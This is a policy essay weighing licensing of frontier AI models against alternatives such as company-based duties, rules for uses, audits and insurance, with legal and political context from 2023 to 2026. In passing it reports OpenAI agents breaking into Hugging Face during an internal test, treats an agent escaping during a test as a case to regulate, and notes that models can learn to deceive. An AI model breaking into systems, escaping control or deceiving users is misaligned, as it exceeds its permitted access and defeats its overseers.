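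Tom Wheeler, who wants more regulation of AI, also opposed Altman's plan. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, and drew on that experience in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters originally got theirs on terms meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over the years the industry had those terms weakened or removed, but it kept its exclusive rights. (Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though Wheeler's conclusion hardly suits Microsoft, whose president had also called for licences.)

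Radio frequencies are scarce, so giving one to a station means denying it to another, whereas an AI authority could license every developer that met its standard. But scarcity doesn't explain why the broadcasters' obligations eroded, and an AI company with a licence could lobby as the broadcasters did. Guha and colleagues cite research that links political spending by doctors' groups to stricter licensing rules in health care.

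Some evidence on how such rules affect new companies comes from other industries. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new medicine to the US market, though that includes research and failed trials as well as meeting the FDA's requirements. They also cite a study in which makers of novel high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers a cleaner test because it took effect on a single day. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new ones fell by half.

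Most of those apps came from small developers, so the result applies poorly to a licence that covers only the largest training runs. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Another $10 million for compliance would add 7 per cent, which is unlikely to stop a company that can raise the first $140 million. The app study would be more relevant if legislators set the threshold too low, or if more companies crossed a fixed threshold over time.

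Large companies can also gain an advantage without a licensing law. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A licensing statute would be public, so new companies could at least read the rules.

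### Power in a few hands

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing could make AI companies stronger than any state, if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because no maker can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service. The developer's own staff would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. Howard adds that the board that grants licenses could be the most powerful group in the world.

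Much of this could happen without a licence. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and most of them keep the weights private. A licence could even reduce their advantage by restricting how they use a model internally, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Howard would instead give everyone access to powerful models. He argues that most people are not malicious and that many defenders will find threats sooner than a few. But a model that could make a company stronger than a state would also be very dangerous in the hands of the few people who are malicious. His approach works only if the model helps defenders more than attackers, which is plausible for software flaws but much less so for pathogens.

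Officials could abuse a licensing power. Americans for Prosperity asked in 2023 whether a conservative chatbot would get a licence, and warned that licensing gives the government a tool to make companies do what it prefers. In June 2026 the government had considerable power over Anthropic even without a licensing law. A statute with published grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder, but it would also give every future administration power over all frontier developers. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on how strictly the courts enforce the statute's limits.

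### Could officials judge an application?

A car's crash test imitates common accidents. Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator could write an equivalent test for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows all its uses in advance. A regulator would also have to decide which updates need a new approval. If all of them do, developers will put off fixing faults, but if none do, the model on sale may soon differ from the one officials approved.

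Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell also found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that FDA-style approval fits frontier AI badly in several respects. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. Harms may also spread from one system to others, and several organisations may share the work of building and running a model. They did not rule out approval regulation, but thought governments should first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods.

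Supporters can reply that regulators gain expertise as they regulate. By October 2022 the FDA had authorised more than 500 medical devices that use AI, most of them in the previous five years. But each device had a specific medical purpose, so this is stronger evidence that an agency can acquire expertise in AI than that it could judge a general-purpose model.

Another reply is that officials don't have to predict a harm to prevent it. Around 1960 a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, did not know about the defects when she first refused to approve it. She thought the evidence of safety was too thin and kept asking for more, and the drug never went on general sale in America. An AI regulator could also withhold approval when the evidence is thin.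 But Kelsey knew what good evidence about a sedative looked like, and experts agree much less on what would count as good evidence about a frontier model.

Careful review also takes time. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 a standard application took 10.1 months, but researchers suggested that the agency had sped up partly by accepting weaker evidence. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off between speed and evidence, with products that go out of date much faster.

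This is probably the most serious objection to a licence today. It is an argument against letting officials refuse one before they have good tests, and it gets weaker as testing improves.

### Would China catch up?

Americans for Prosperity also warned that licensing would let China close the gap with the United States. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a 10-month wait for approval would erase the whole lead, but a six-week review would leave most of it.

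Delaying a model's release need not delay research. Under a licence to deploy, a company could work on its next model while officials reviewed the last one. Each release would come six weeks later, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The company would lose some revenue that it could have spent on research. A licence to train could do more damage, because it might leave chips and engineers idle.

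Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders even though their government reviews chatbots, but tests for catastrophic risk would be harder to run than those reviews. A licence could also protect the American lead by requiring developers to guard their model weights against theft. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly argue in *Governing AI R&D* that approval regulation would keep valuable technology from rivals.

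### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are official acts that stop speech before it happens, such as requiring permission to publish. Whether an AI licence is constitutional therefore depends partly on whether it restricts speech.

Opponents of licensing often cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student in the 1990s who needed the State Department's permission under export rules to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the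 case, which then ended in a settlement. Other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning, but in 2001 one of them still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights differ from source code because people don't use them to communicate. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert can't tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. Someone could learn something by studying the weights, but he cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that people can also learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, which doesn't make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights.

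A licence to deploy might face more difficulty under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing weights, because it could stop people from using a model to write or to get answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a chatbot's outputs are expressive and deserve the same protection as other expression. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the judge in the Florida case against Character.AI was "not prepared" to treat such outputs as speech at that stage, and that the parties settled before any court gave a final answer.

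A licensing requirement could survive even if a court decided that it restricted speech. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required of such schemes: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a government duty to justify any refusal. The last requirement fits awkwardly with FDA-style approval, where the company must prove its product is safe. A scheme might not need these safeguards if it regulated only how a developer released a model, regardless of the model's output. But a test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on the content of its answers, so a court might require the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard few laws meet.

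Mark and Scher think an AI licence could pass that test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in resolving disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Scher works for MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has a reason to hope courts will agree. Their legal argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on a licence for AI models.

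Rules milder than licensing also have constitutional problems. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law but thought xAI might still win. xAI appealed to a court that has already blocked California laws requiring internet companies to report on harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that a duty to disclose facts is easier to defend than a duty to give opinions on a disputed risk. A legislature that required public risk reports instead of licences, hoping to avoid a First Amendment challenge, might therefore face one anyway.

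### The case for acting before anyone is hurt

All these costs might be worth paying if a licence could prevent a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't repair one. Suppose a company plans to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

(1/1,000) × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

If the company is worth $500 billion, that is the most it can pay, so the damages it expects to owe are only

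(1/1,000) × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

A safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion would be well worth it for society. The company would lose $1.5 billion by paying for it, so it would have little reason to do so unless its managers cared about the damage for other reasons. If the disaster cost $100 billion, the company could pay for all the damage and the gap would disappear.

The argument depends on several premises, including that AI could do damage on this scale, which nobody has shown or can rule out. Mark and Scher share Elon Musk's worry from 2017 that rules written after an AI disaster would come too late. Congress was able to create the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but Mark and Scher fear that an AI system more capable than people might leave no chance to recover.

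Guha and colleagues offer a different precedent. In 2010 scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome, Congress held a hearing, and commentators warned that amateurs would soon make bioweapons at home. By 2023 nothing of the kind had happened. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but weak evidence that the risk was negligible. Even if the chance of a disaster had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 13 quiet years would have been

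0.99^13 ≈ 88 per cent.

The argument also assumes that officials could recognise when a model is dangerous, or at least when there is too little evidence that it is safe, more reliably than its developer does. Developers know more about their models, but they also profit from releasing them. An independent reviewer who knew somewhat less might still make better decisions, but not if the reviewer's tests were close to guesswork. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for harms that are very large and possible to test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and weaker for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

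### What could governments do instead?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies rather than to individual models. It would cover any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Bank regulation is a precedent, because banks' products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

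A company-based law avoids some awkward questions about how to count training compute. Lawmakers writing a compute-based law must decide whether to include failed training runs, or the operations another model used to generate training data. They must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company-based law could instead require developers to report regularly on any dangerous abilities they have found. It could also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm.

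Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but banking and labour regulators already know how to treat related firms as one. A more serious weakness is that a company may build or copy a dangerous model while spending little. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Their approach settles only whom to regulate. The duties could range from publishing reports to inspections as strict as those for nuclear plants, and a legislature could combine the approach with a licence.

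Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. A hospital or bank that used AI for something risky would have to meet safety standards. He argues that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. That is literally true, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could have had duties under such a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can't detect or fix a tendency to deceive that a model learned in training.

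Rules on how AI is used can also be burdensome. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs and to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Wheeler prefers a new federal agency that sets standards for the effects of all AI products. He compares this to the FCC's limits on radio signals, which applied even to a talking Elmo doll but left its design to the maker. The comparison works well for fraud or discrimination, but it is harder to set a limit on an effect nobody has seen yet.

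Transparency rules with independent audits would give the public and officials better information than a licence would, at a lower cost to developers. An auditor could find poor safeguards before release, but somebody else would need the power to act on the findings. The transparency and audit duties would also have to apply regardless of what a developer finds in its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

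Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem of companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. An insurer would have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge careless developers more. In the United States, nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund cover about $16 billion, which would be less than 0.2 per cent of the damage in the $10 trillion example. Insurers also have almost no record of AI disasters to base prices on, so they might exclude the worst risks or refuse cover.

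The table shows how each approach would deal with a biased hiring tool, an agent that escapes during an internal test, and an open-weight release that could help someone make a weapon.

| Approach | Biased hiring tool | Escape during a test | Dangerous open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to develop and deploy | Mostly outside its scope | Can set conditions for testing | Can refuse publication |
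| Duties on large companies | Mostly outside their scope | Can require safe procedures | Can require a risk assessment, but only from large developers |
| Rules for uses | Apply directly | Don't apply | Apply to later users, if officials can find them |
| Transparency and audits | Can reveal the bias | Can reveal weak safeguards | Can reveal the danger, but not stop the release |
| Liability and insurance | Can compensate applicants | Can compensate victims | Can compensate victims up to a limit |

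Officials would need a licensing requirement, or a similar power to block a release, to stop a developer in their jurisdiction from publishing model weights. For most other harms in the table, at least one alternative to licensing would work as well or better.

### What each side wants in 2026

The Trump administration officially opposes a licensing agency. In March 2026 it asked Congress to leave AI to existing sector regulators and to override state laws on how companies develop models, according to *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI* (Gold, 2026). The administration says that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. It also benefits politically from the industry's investment, and a system without a statute lets it decide case by case. By October the law and policy site Lawfare had published *The Many Open Questions About the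 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), whose title treats the unpublished testing framework as licensing in practice.

Some companies that had welcomed the administration's light touch came to regret it. In June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the proposed vetting of models had left some in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, published the same month, EFF lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach haphazard at best and said the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic.

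Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that Anthropic was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying by late 2025 and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stricter oversight. Anthropic markets itself as a careful developer, so it would gain if the law forced its competitors to be equally careful. But it would have to obey the same law, and after June 2026 it also had good reason to want limits on officials' power over it.

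OpenAI's position has changed more. The licences Altman supported in 2023 would mainly have restricted companies trying to catch up with OpenAI, but by 2025 he opposed prior approval. Both a licence and an informal review, like the one that limited GPT-5.6, can delay OpenAI's products, but a process it can't predict would hurt the company most.

Investors in smaller companies stand to gain from lighter rules. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, called the White House's March framework "a big step". Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, compared it to saccharine, "empty of nutrition".

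Some former officials from both parties support a measure less strict than licensing. In May 2026 Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden administration adviser, jointly asked Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic.
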